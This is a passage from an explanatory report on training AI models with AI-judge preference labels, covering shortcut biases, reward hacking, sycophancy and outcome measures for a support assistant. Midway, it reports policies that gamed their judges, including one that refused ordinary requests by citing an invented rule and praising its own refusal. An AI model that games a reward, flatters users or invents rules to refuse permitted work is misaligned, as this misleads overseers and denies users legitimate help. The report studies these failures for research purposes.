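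With the new pairs, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench barely changed. Disagreement fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. The 3.4-point drop for length could be chance. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. These increases could also be chance, but the direction makes sense because the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did, so there was no such bias to correct.

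Zhou and colleagues applied a similar idea to judges as well as reward models. They used GPT-4o to write extra rejected answers that contained subtle errors and strongly displayed the target feature. In a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B, training that included these answers reduced the share of correct verdicts that became wrong from 26.9% to 10.8%, while the same training without them reduced it only to 20.7%. In a reward model based on the same model, the share was 12.2% with the new method and 33.3% with ordinary training.

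But the retrained reward model was more accurate on the altered pairs (80.5%) than on the originals (75.5%). The altered pairs probably weren't inherently easier, because the untrained Qwen judge had done worse on them. The superficial feature was always in the worse answer of an altered pair, so the retrained model may have learned the opposite shortcut of treating flattery or formatting as a sign of a bad answer.

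The retrained judge also did somewhat worse on other tests. It scored 49.7% on JudgeBench's hard questions, compared with 53.4% for the version trained without the biased answers. When Zhou and colleagues added biased examples until there were as many as ordinary ones, the judge's score on RMB, another general test, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

A developer could reduce the risk of overcorrection by also including pairs in which the better answer has the feature. For the shop, these should include pairs in which a kind, detailed refusal is better than a curt one. Otherwise, a judge that has learned to penalize warmth might reject Answer C along with Answer B.

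## How a shortcut in the labels becomes trained behaviour

Retraining a judge can weaken a shortcut, but some labels will still favour answers just because they are long or warm. One such label hardly matters among tens of thousands, but many become a problem when they share a feature that the policy can learn.

### What one pair adds

The DPO gradient, the direction in which each pair moves the policy's parameters, explains why. In the notation used earlier, Rafailov and colleagues show that one pair moves the parameters in proportion to

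$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y_l) - s(y_w))\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

∇ is the change in the parameters that most increases the quantity after it. The term in square brackets therefore makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. The weight in front is 0.5 at the first step and approaches 0 once the policy's ranking of the pair matches the label. What the two answers share largely cancels inside the brackets, so the policy learns mostly from their differences.

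Suppose, as a simplification, that a single parameter controls how strongly the policy favours long answers. At the start of training, each pair with a longer chosen answer turns this parameter up one step, and each pair with a shorter one turns it down. With 10,000 pairs, the result depends on the labels:

- If the labels have nothing to do with length, about 5,000 pairs turn the parameter up and 5,000 turn it down. Chance typically leaves a difference of about 100 steps.
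- If the judge picks the longer answer 61% of the time, 6,100 pairs turn it up and 3,900 turn it down, a difference of 2,200 steps.

With a million pairs, chance would produce a difference of about 1,000 steps, and the judge's preference would produce one of 220,000. As a share of the data, the effect of chance falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the push towards length stays at 22%. The push fades as the policy changes, and in this example it stops when the policy's implicit reward gives the longer answer a 61% chance of winning.

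Random errors only slow down how fast a model learns quality. The careless labeller from the first section, who lowered the share of correct labels from 90% to 74%, would cut the net push towards correct answers from 8,000 steps to 4,800. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested this on reward models. With a quarter of the training labels corrupted at random, the RewardBench score was 0.804, still competitive with the score from clean labels. With entirely random labels, it was 0.532, about chance.

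Developers can even correct for random errors if they know how common these are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss for a method called robust DPO, which assumes that a share ε of the labels point the wrong way at random:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

The second term is the loss with the label reversed. For the careless labeller, ε is 0.2, and the correction turns the observed 74% back into 90%. But the same correction makes a systematic error worse. If a judge that favours generous answers picks the correct answer only 30% of the time, setting ε to 0.2 lowers that figure to 17%, because the formula treats some of the correct labels as accidents.

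AI labels often contain systematic errors. *DeDPO* (2026), a study of image generators, compared an AI judge's labels with human ones and found consistent patterns in the disagreements. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that human raters who share working conditions can also make errors in the same direction, which the reward model then learns.

### Learning a shortcut from correct labels

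A policy can also learn a shortcut when the labels are correct. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a policy can learn a shortcut, using a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features. The direct route is the one described above, where chosen answers have more of the irrelevant feature on average. The second route, called leakage, occurs when the irrelevant feature is correlated with quality. If better answers also tend to be longer, the policy learns to favour length as well as quality. A shop whose best agents write long replies could therefore train its assistant to write long replies, even when they are bad.

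Both routes depend on the kind of pairs in the dataset, not the number. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* found in actual training that DPO performed poorly when all the chosen answers came from one model and all the rejected ones from another. The share of pairs that the policy's implicit reward ranked correctly differed by about 27% between this setup and one that used a larger pool of models and an outside judge, although the prompts and the difference in quality were meant to be the same. The researchers conclude that the policy had learned to recognise the two models, which is easier than learning what makes an answer good.

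### A jury with a shared preference

A small model shows what voting and filtering do to a shortcut. Suppose judge j compares two answers and computes a score gap of

$$g_j = d_q + b\,d_s + e_j$$

where d_q is the difference in true quality, d_s is the difference in the shortcut feature, such as length, and e_j is the judge's own random error. All three are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The number b, here 0.5, is the weight that every judge gives to the shortcut. The judge picks the first answer if the gap is positive. The model gives these results:

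| Source of the labels | Picks the better answer | Picks the answer with more of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 73% | 61% |
| Mean of nine judges | 83% | 64% |
| Mean of unlimited judges | 85% | 65% |
| Nine judges, most confident fifth of pairs | Over 99% | 79% |

Adding judges raises accuracy because their random errors cancel. But it also makes the labels favour the shortcut slightly more often, because those errors had offset part of the judges' shared preference for it.

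The improvement is also very uneven. When the better answer has more of the shortcut, going from one judge to nine cuts the error rate from 16% to 3%. When the worse answer has more of it, as in the kettle case, the same change cuts the error rate only from 38% to 31%, and no number of judges can bring it below 30%.

A pair gets a very large score gap mostly when quality and the shortcut favour the same answer, so the confidence filter keeps those pairs and drops many in which a plain answer beats a padded one. An audit would find fewer than one error in 100 of the remaining labels, yet in 79% of the pairs the chosen answer has more of the shortcut feature than the rejected one.

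A reward model fitted to any of these four sets would learn to give the shortcut half as much weight as quality. Averaging shrinks e_j and filtering selects on the total gap, but neither changes the ratio between d_q and b·d_s. The developer therefore needs both accurate labels and pairs in which the better answer lacks the feature, but the filter removes many of those pairs.

Judges from different providers may have different values of b. If the nine values range from 0 to 1 with an average of 0.5, the mean score still gives the shortcut half the weight of quality. The shortcut disappears only if some judges penalise it. With three judges at 0.5, three at 0 and three at −0.5, the average is 0 and the reward model learns quality alone. Soumik's padding test suggests that Claude Sonnet 4 would penalise length.

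The shortcut is also easier to find when judges have different values of b, because they disagree most on pairs with a large difference in length, and a developer can look for that pattern. If every judge has the same b, the shortcut causes no disagreement.

### Over-optimisation

Once a reward model has learned a shortcut, stronger training makes the policy use it more. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derived a simple rule for this in a paper on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. For any behaviour that an answer either shows (g = 1) or doesn't (g = 0), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that

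$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\ e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

for the policy that best satisfies the penalised objective behind RLHF and DPO. The left side is the change in how often the behaviour occurs. The right side is positive if, among the original policy's answers, the ones that show the behaviour tend to have higher values of exp(r/β), where r is the reward. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the original policy's answers.

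Suppose the shop's assistant promises a late refund in 20% of its drafts, and the reward model scores those drafts 0.7 and the rest 0.5. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the promise by 7.4, which raises its share from 20% to 65%. If the developer weakens the penalty by halving β, the share rises to 93%. If the original policy makes the promise in only one draft in 1,000, training with β at 0.1 raises the share to only about 0.7%. A shortcut in the reward is therefore most dangerous when the policy already uses it fairly often.

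To see how common such rewards are, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake for each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, larger samples produced more agreement on those questions and less on the others, as the theory predicts.

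The paper attributes this to human preference data and suggests that AI feedback based on explicit rules could avoid it. That may be optimistic, since the AI judges Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured flattery more than people did.

A policy can also become worse overall while its reward keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation. To extend the shortcut model to this case, suppose the policy's drafts vary in quality q and length s, independently and with variance 1, and the reward is q + 0.5s. Training at strength t = 1/β then raises average quality by t and average length by 0.5t. Suppose also that length reduces the answer's value to the reader by 0.5s², so a little extra length does little harm but a lot makes the answer tiresome.

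| Training strength t | Gain in reward | Gain in quality | Added cost of length | Net gain for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 8 | 8.0 | 0.0 |

Until t = 4, the reward and the reader's benefit both rise, so the reward is a good guide to the benefit. After that, the reward keeps rising while the benefit falls, and at t = 8 the extra length has cancelled the whole improvement. A developer who tracked only the reward would see steady progress throughout.

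### Policies that learned to please a judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested over-optimisation on real language models in March 2026. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge in place of people because they needed a reference that could grade thousands of answers. It scored about 164,000 training examples from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first.

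Each small judge then supplied the rewards for training three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 prompts that were not in the judges' training data. During this training, both the small judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 further prompts.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the task well. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but didn't prevent it. Neither did a penalty for drifting from the original policy.

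Policies trained with the best reasoning judges kept improving according to gpt-oss-120b, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But the Llama policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule that forbade them, and praise its own refusal. It did this consistently in the more than 100 examples that Liu and colleagues inspected.

The trick also worked on the creative-writing part of a public test, Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. This 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). It scored only 39.1% on the test's hard prompts. But a second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, again by exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

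How well a judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b beforehand was a poor guide to what it would do in training:

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned only from rewards | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | High |
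| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | High |

Agreement is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. The judge in the second row agreed best with gpt-oss-120b but still led to reward hacking, while the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge led to high scores despite lower agreement. The researchers measured agreement on ordinary answers, and training then pushed the policies towards unusual ones. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with written criteria. Altered rubrics can preserve a judge's agreement with benchmark labels and still shift the trained policy's behaviour. Using several judges reduces this effect but does not remove it.

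"High" in the last two rows means that gpt-oss-120b gave the policy high scores, and the Llama policy earned those scores with useless answers. The small judges were trained to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so they probably shared its weaknesses, and a policy that learned to exploit a weakness in one could exploit it in the other. GPT-4.1 also comes from OpenAI, so the Arena-Hard result is only weak evidence that the same pattern would work on judges from other companies. The other two policies did not do as well on that benchmark. Still, rewriting gpt-oss-120b's prompt to warn against this exact pattern did not help it detect the pattern.

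These experiments used continuous reinforcement learning against a live judge, which gives a policy many chances to find a shortcut. DPO on a fixed set of pairs gives it fewer, because the judge doesn't score the policy's new answers during training. A support assistant that learned to make slightly warmer promises would also be harder to spot than one that refused every request.

### Better labels from the same judge

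Some of these errors may be avoidable without a new judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested whether a policy learns more from a probe's labels than from the judge's own verdicts. Their probe is a small classifier that takes the judge's internal activations as input. They labelled the same pairs with the judge's verdicts, the probe and human gold labels, then used DPO to train a small policy on each set. They measured each policy's accuracy on held-out pairs with human labels.

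| Pairs and policy | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, 1.5B policy | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.825 |
| LLMBar, 3B policy | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.863 |
| RewardBench 2, 1.5B policy | 0.906 | 0.931 | 0.960 |
| RewardBench 2, 1.5B policy, different judge | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| RewardBench 2, 3B policy | 0.923 | 0.934 | 0.963 |

In the first row, the judge's verdicts on the LLMBar pairs were right only 53% of the time, and the policy trained on them scored below chance. Training on the probe's labels instead closed about 90% of the gap to the policy trained on gold labels. But the test had only 80 items, of which the policies trained on verdicts, probe labels and gold labels got 37, 63 and 66 right. That is enough to show that the probe's labels were better than the verdicts, but not how close they came to the gold labels.

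LLMBar is also the most favourable case, and part of the policy's gain could come from learning to pick the shorter answer, which is usually correct on LLMBar. On RewardBench 2, where the verdicts were already good, the probe added only 0.011 to 0.025. Mukherjee and Sitaram do not claim that probe labels equal human ones, and the probe must be trained on human labels.

A second experiment with probe labels was less encouraging for DPO. In a small human evaluation, *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found that the policy trained on probe labels won 42% of comparisons with one trained on random labels and lost 28%. It won 22% and lost 61% against a policy trained on the 50,000 original labels. With IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers, the policy trained on probe labels did much better, winning 76%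 of comparisons with the one trained on the original labels. But it won only 53% against the one trained on random labels. That is hard to explain if the original labels were any good, so the result needs repeating on a larger sample.

### When the policy supplies the next round

Many developers repeat the process. The newly trained policy writes fresh answers, the judges compare them, and the results train the next version. This keeps the labels relevant to the policy's current mistakes, but it can also compound a shortcut. If judges favour length, the first round makes the answers longer, and the second selects the longest of those. If the developer also uses the latest policy as the new reference, the penalty for drifting from the reference limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total.

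An early example is *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), in which a model wrote answers, judged them itself and trained on those judgements. Its answers scored higher on automatic tests but also grew longer from round to round.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which the reward is the log-probability that the model gives to its own answer. Training then favours whatever the model was already likely to write. An assistant might initially promise the late refund 60% of the time and refuse it 40% of the time. If each round squares these probabilities and rescales them to total 100%, the share of promises rises to 69%, 84% and 96% in three rounds. The same process would strengthen a correct refusal that started at 60%. Training adds no information about the refund rules, so the outcome depends on which answer was more likely at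 the start.

Repeated rounds of training can also correct a bias. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), researchers studied an unwanted behaviour that tended to occur in the better answers. After each round, they added comparisons of the latest policy's answers to the data, trained a new reward model, and restarted reinforcement learning from the original policy so that changes to the policy would not accumulate across rounds. In each of the first three rounds, the behaviour quickly approached appearing in every answer. It spread more slowly in the fourth round and much less in the fifth, because the newly added comparisons favoured it less. The policy's win rate also rose more slowly in the fifth round, so the correction sacrificed some quality.

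A pair of equally long answers gives the policy no gradient toward longer or shorter answers, and a pair in which the judge rejects the longer answer moves the policy toward shorter ones. New rounds help when their labels include such corrections. If the judges still prefer longer answers and the answers still vary in length, each round strengthens the policy's bias toward length.

### Controlling length during training

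The most direct remedy is to subtract a length penalty from the reward. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) describes a recent version in which the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt and the length terms within the group add up to zero. The developers added these terms even though their judge was strong, scoring 88.3 on part of JudgeBench when averaged over both answer orders.

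The four kettle answers from the section on training pairs show how such a term could work. Their average length is 80 tokens. Each answer would lose 0.02 points for every token above the average and gain 0.02 for every token below it.

| Answer | Length | Original score | Length term | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (promises the forbidden refund) | 150 | 9 | −1.4 | 7.6 |
| C (refuses kindly, suggests selling) | 75 | 8 | +0.1 | 8.1 |
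| A (refuses in two sentences) | 35 | 6 | +0.9 | 6.9 |
| D (explains descaling) | 60 | 3 | +0.4 | 3.4 |

C now wins, which is the right result. It wins at any rate between about 0.013 and 0.05 points per token. Below that range B still wins, and above it the curt Answer A wins. But B loses here only because it is long. A 75-token version of the same false promise would keep its score of about 9 and beat C.

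Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing a single bias redirects training pressure elsewhere. Suppose a reward gives quality a weight of 1, and length and warmth weights of 0.5 each. If the developer removes length from the reward and lets the policy move as far from its reference as before, the gains in warmth and quality both become about 10% larger. The fix is still worth making because quality improves, but the developer should measure warmth as well as length afterwards.

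*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) proposes versions of RLHF and DPO that address wrong labels, over-optimisation and long-windedness together. Shapira and colleagues instead penalise the unwanted behaviour, by the smallest amount that stops training from making it more common. In the earlier refund example, that amount is 0.2, the same as the extra reward the promises received, and it would hold their share at 20%. The shop would want a larger penalty, because 20% is still far too many. Shapira and colleagues proved that their penalty is the least disruptive correction but did not test it in training. It requires a reliable way to detect the behaviour. Detection is difficult for subtle agreement but easy for late refunds, where a program can compare dates.

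### Pairs that should tie

Instead of penalising a feature, developers can show the policy that it doesn't matter. Moya and colleagues do this with ties, pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in an irrelevant feature. For the kettle, one answer could be the plain refusal and the other the same refusal with padding. Each wins half the time, so the loss for a tie is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big]$$

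where m is the difference between the policy's implicit rewards for the two answers. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when m is 0 and the policy has no preference. If the policy favours the padded answer by 1, the loss is 0.81 and training pushes m back towards 0.

The altered pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used can teach a model to avoid a feature, while ties teach it to ignore the feature. The effect of ties depends on how many there are. In the earlier example with a single parameter for length, the longer answer won 61% of 10,000 pairs. Adding 10,000 ties lowers this to 55.5%, which halves the learned preference for length.

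Using ties takes computing time, so Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, looked for the most useful ones. A tie that the policy already treats as equal has no effect. For a policy trained once with ordinary DPO, their simplest rule picks the ties with the largest m in either direction, which requires running the model but not training it. They prove that this is the best rule of its kind under fairly strong assumptions. In tests on simple models, neural networks and language models, their selection rules reduced the use of irrelevant features about as much as random selection did, but with fewer ties.

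Tie training still requires someone to decide that two answers are equally good. In *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, an online discussion of the method, one of the researchers agreed that it can't take a policy beyond the best check available. It can reduce reliance on features that fool a quick check but not a careful one. For the shop, a careful check would include the refund rules. A developer who didn't check them might label the friendly refusal and the friendly promise a tie, which would teach the assistant that the difference doesn't matter.

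### Ensembles and early stopping

A developer can also train several reward models and combine their scores. Averaging the scores doesn't remove errors the models share, just as averaging judges' scores doesn't remove errors the judges share. A more cautious rule uses the lowest score. Suppose three reward models score the forbidden promise 9, 8 and 4 and the kind refusal 8, 7 and 7. The refusal wins narrowly on the average, 7.3 to 7.0, and clearly on the lowest score, 7 to 4. If the third model also gave the promise a high score, say 8, the promise would win under both rules. Liu and colleagues list ensembles of judges and prompts among the defences that future work should develop, but they didn't include one in their experiments.

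Early stopping means ending training before over-optimisation sets in. It would have worked well in the experiments with non-reasoning judges, because the scores from gpt-oss-120b peaked and then fell. Scores from the judge that supplied the rewards showed no such decline, so the developer needs a second measure that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. With the reasoning judges, even the gpt-oss-120b scores were no use as a warning, because they rose fastest as the policies learned to exploit that model. A developer who kept the highest-scoring version would have kept one of the worst. Reading a few dozen answers every hundred steps would have revealed the problem with very little effort.

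### Why AI labels still often work

AI labels did about as well as human ones in the experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Banerjee and colleagues, despite the failures described above. The shortcut model helps explain how both can be true. In that model, a reward that gives the shortcut half the weight of quality still produces 89% of the quality improvement that a perfect reward would at the same distance from the reference policy. Human labels contain shortcuts too, so the real difference between the two sources may be smaller than this 11% shortfall. A test on ordinary messages could easily miss a shortfall of this size, especially if the graders also like longer answers.

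Training the assistant on AI labels could therefore be the right choice for the shop and still make the assistant worse at handling late refunds. For most customer questions, a warm, detailed answer is also correct, so the judges' shortcut does little harm. The wrong labels are concentrated in the few kinds of message where the rules require a disappointing answer, and an average win rate is a poor measure of how the assistant handles those.

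## Why agreement between judges does not show that customers were helped

Win rates have another weakness, which affects every kind of message. They record what judges or human raters think of an answer, not what happened to the customer who received it. If nine judges compare the shop's newly trained assistant with the old one and all prefer the new one, the shop still doesn't know whether the new assistant solves more customers' problems.

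Test designers distinguish reliability from validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it, or having someone else take it, gives the same result. It is valid if it measures what its user wants to know. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilos too much is reliable, but its readings are wrong.

Agreement between judges is evidence of reliability, which is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. In the standard theory of testing, a score's correlation with any outcome can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If two runs of a judge correlate at 0.64, its scores can't correlate above 0.8 with any outcome. But even if the runs correlate perfectly, the scores could have no correlation with whether customers were helped.

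*LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guidelines for using AI judges, notes that developers commonly support a judge's validity by showing that its scores correlate with human ones, which researchers call convergent validity. This evidence is only as good as the human scores, and the shop uses those scores as a stand-in for whether customers were helped.

### Three links that don't form a chain

An argument from agreeing judges to helped customers needs three separate facts:

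- The judges agree with one another.
- The judges agree with human raters.
- The answers that human raters prefer lead to better outcomes for customers.

Agreement between judges is the easiest of these to measure but the weakest evidence, since a jury of nine may provide only about as much information as two independent votes. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested six judges on whether AI agents had used software tools correctly and found that all six failed in similar ways on hard requests. Checks against human raters are better evidence, but they don't measure whether the customer was helped.

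Even good evidence for two of these links may not be enough. Let r_JR be the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings, and r_RO the correlation between the ratings and the customer outcome. The correlation between judge and outcome, r_JO, can then lie anywhere in this range:

$$r_{JR}\,r_{RO} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{JR}^2)(1-r_{RO}^2)}$$

With correlations of 0.7 and 0.5, this is 0.35 ± 0.62, so r_JO can be anything from −0.27 to 0.97. The judge could be an excellent guide to what helps customers, or it could slightly favour answers that don't help them. Raising the agreement between judge and raters to 0.9 narrows the range to 0.07–0.83. The correlation r_JO is certain to be positive only if the squares of the two known correlations add up to more than 1.

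A judge's scores can correlate with human ratings, and those ratings with customer outcomes, even when the judge's scores do not correlate with the outcomes. Suppose human raters value warmth and accuracy equally, the judge rewards only warmth, and only accuracy solves the customer's problem. If warmth and accuracy are unrelated, the judge's scores and the outcome each have a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings, but zero correlation with each other. If warm answers tend to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.3, the two correlations with the ratings fall only to 0.59, while the correlation between the judge's scores and the outcome becomes −0.3.

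The extremes are unlikely in practice. If the judge's scores add no information about the outcome beyond what is in the human ratings, r_JO is the product of the other two correlations, 0.35. But a developer can't tell where in the range a judge falls without measuring outcomes.

### What a judge cannot see

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines an ordinary AI judge as a function of two inputs, the answer and the context supplied with it. For the kettle, the context might include the customer's message, the order date and the 30-day rule. It can't include whether the refund arrived, the customer wrote again or the shop kept its promise, because the judge picks a label before any of these things can happen.

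A judge can still try to predict the outcome, and its accuracy may depend on how the question is worded. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested this with explanations of denied requests, for which the researchers could calculate exactly whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed. Three judges each rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5 on whether the reasons were true, whether acting on them would work, and how good the explanation was overall. The table shows how well each rating separated explanations that would work from those that wouldn't, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

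| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correctness | Correctness rating | "Would it work?" rating | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

Most explanations passed as correct, including many that would have led the person to change the wrong thing. Two of the judges were very good at predicting whether the advice would work, and the third was not. The quality ratings also predicted this well, possibly because the judges had just considered the outcome in the same prompt. A shop could similarly ask judges "Will this customer receive the money within five working days?" instead of "Is this answer correct?", but it would need real outcomes to find out which judges predict accurately.

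In those experiments, fixed rules determined the outcome, but people's reactions are harder to predict. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four judges could tell which parts of personalised research reports real users had liked or disliked. The judges saw the same papers and notes as the users, along with six worked examples. None did better than always guessing the more common reaction.

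### Outcome measures and their faults

The shop can measure what happened to a customer in several ways, and each has gaps.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed resolution | The customer says the answer helped | A promise that fails after the customer's thanks |
| Assumed resolution | The customer leaves without asking for more help | Customers who give up |
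| Repeat contact | The customer returns with the same problem within a set period | Customers who phone, use another address or give up |
| Satisfaction survey | The customer's own rating | Customers who don't reply, and anything that happens later |
| Retention | The customer is still buying months later | Whether the answer, the price or the delivery made the difference |

How long a company waits before counting a problem as resolved matters a great deal. SparrowDesk, a vendor of support software, counts a resolution as confirmed if the customer writes something like "that helped" and there are no further messages for 24 hours. A customer who reads Answer B's promise of money within five working days will probably say thank you and wait. By the time the customer returns to ask where the money is, SparrowDesk's rule will have counted the conversation as a success, but a 14-day waiting period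 would catch the problem.

Survey results can be skewed by who replies. Suppose 800 of 1,000 customers are satisfied and 200 are not. If 5% of the satisfied customers and 20% of the others answer the survey, the shop gets 40 replies from each group and concludes that only half its customers are satisfied. The survey could still compare two assistants fairly well if each group's reply rate were the same for both assistants. But an assistant that asks for a rating right after making a charming promise could change who replies as well as what rating they give.

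### Fin Apex and the meaning of "resolved"

The best-known support model developed around outcomes comes from the customer-service company Intercom. In 2026 Intercom replaced the general-purpose model that wrote the answers for Fin, its AI support assistant, with its own model, Fin Apex 1.0. VentureBeat reports that Intercom started from an openly available model and trained it by reinforcement learning "grounded in real resolution outcomes".

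In benchmarks that Intercom shared with VentureBeat, Apex resolved 73.1% of customer issues without human help, compared with 71.1% for both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 and 69.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* adds that the resolution rate at one large gaming company rose overnight from 68% to 75%. Fin reports that a later version, Apex 2.0, had 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations (invented statements) than version 1.0.

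These are the company's own figures, and they depend on its definition of a resolution. Intercom counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the last answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. A frustrated customer who leaves without asking for more help therefore counts as an assumed resolution. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom stops counting the resolution. By default, it also hands customers to a person when it detects frustration, and it doesn't charge for that. But it charges $0.99 for each resolution, so it has a financial interest in a broad definition.

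Some businesses that use Fin have objected to how it counts resolutions. *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a forum post by bosbeest, complains about conversations in which staff noticed that Fin's answer was wrong and corrected it before the customer could ask for a person. Intercom replied that a conversation still counts as resolved if the customer got an answer and didn't ask for further help, even if staff stepped in afterwards.

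Whether resolutions are confirmed or assumed could matter as much as the two-point lead. Suppose 1,000 conversations with the old model ended in 300 confirmed and 411 assumed resolutions, and 1,000 with the new one ended in 290 confirmed and 441 assumed. The resolution rate would rise from 71.1% to 73.1%, although fewer customers said they had been helped. Nothing suggests that this happened with Apex, and the reported gain for version 2.0 is in confirmed resolutions, the stricter measure. But Fin gives only the relative gain, not the underlying rates.

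Training on such outcomes raises the same problem as training on a judge's verdicts. If assumed resolutions earn a reward, a policy could learn to write answers that discourage customers from replying. VentureBeat reports that Intercom trained the model to distinguish customers whose issue is solved from those who are still frustrated, which should help. Intercom's standard report also lists assumed and confirmed resolution rates separately, so a business that uses Fin can check its own.

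### Preferences from working support agents

A less direct way to move labels closer to the customer is to collect them from staff who are dealing with the case at the time. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a pilot at Airbnb with 40 human support agents, who labelled more than 5,000 cases while serving customers in the United States. For each case:

1. A language model drafted two replies using the company's policies, guides and booking details, and the agent saw them in random order.
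2. The agent marked which reply was better and by how much.
3. The agent recorded whether to use the reply, and why.
4. The agent rated the documents behind the reply and added any missing ones.
5. A human expert and a language model looked for contradictions, such as an agent who preferred one reply but sent the other.

The developers then used the resulting pairs to retrain the model that writes replies and the models that search for documents. Each retraining cycle took weeks instead of months.

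| Measure | Before | Trained on offline labels | Trained on live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correct answers | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |
| Overlap with the sources people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |

People preferred the retrained model's replies in 60% of comparisons and the old model's in 33%. Agents' use of the suggested replies rose by 4.5%.

In a separate comparison, training on replies that agents preferred had different effects from training on replies they also used. Training on replies that agents had marked clearly better raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the overlap with human citations from 0.123 to 0.109. When the developers kept only pairs whose winning reply the agent had also adopted, helpfulness was 0.718 and the overlap rose to 0.137. An agent who sends a reply takes some responsibility for it, which seems to filter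 out replies that only read well.

Even so, the pilot measured what staff thought and did. Zhao and colleagues leave customer satisfaction and how long cases took to resolve to future work. Their helpfulness score came partly from GPT-4 and partly from a model trained on staff preferences, and each agreed with experts about 80% of the time.

They also report a correlation above 0.90 between the language model and the human experts who checked the agents' labels. But the correlation was calculated from eight pairs of averages, one for each combination of labelling step and timing. In one pair, the experts' average was 70.3% and the model's was 57.6%. A high correlation between averages doesn't show that the model and the experts would give the same verdict on a particular case.

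### Financial advice that scored well and did less

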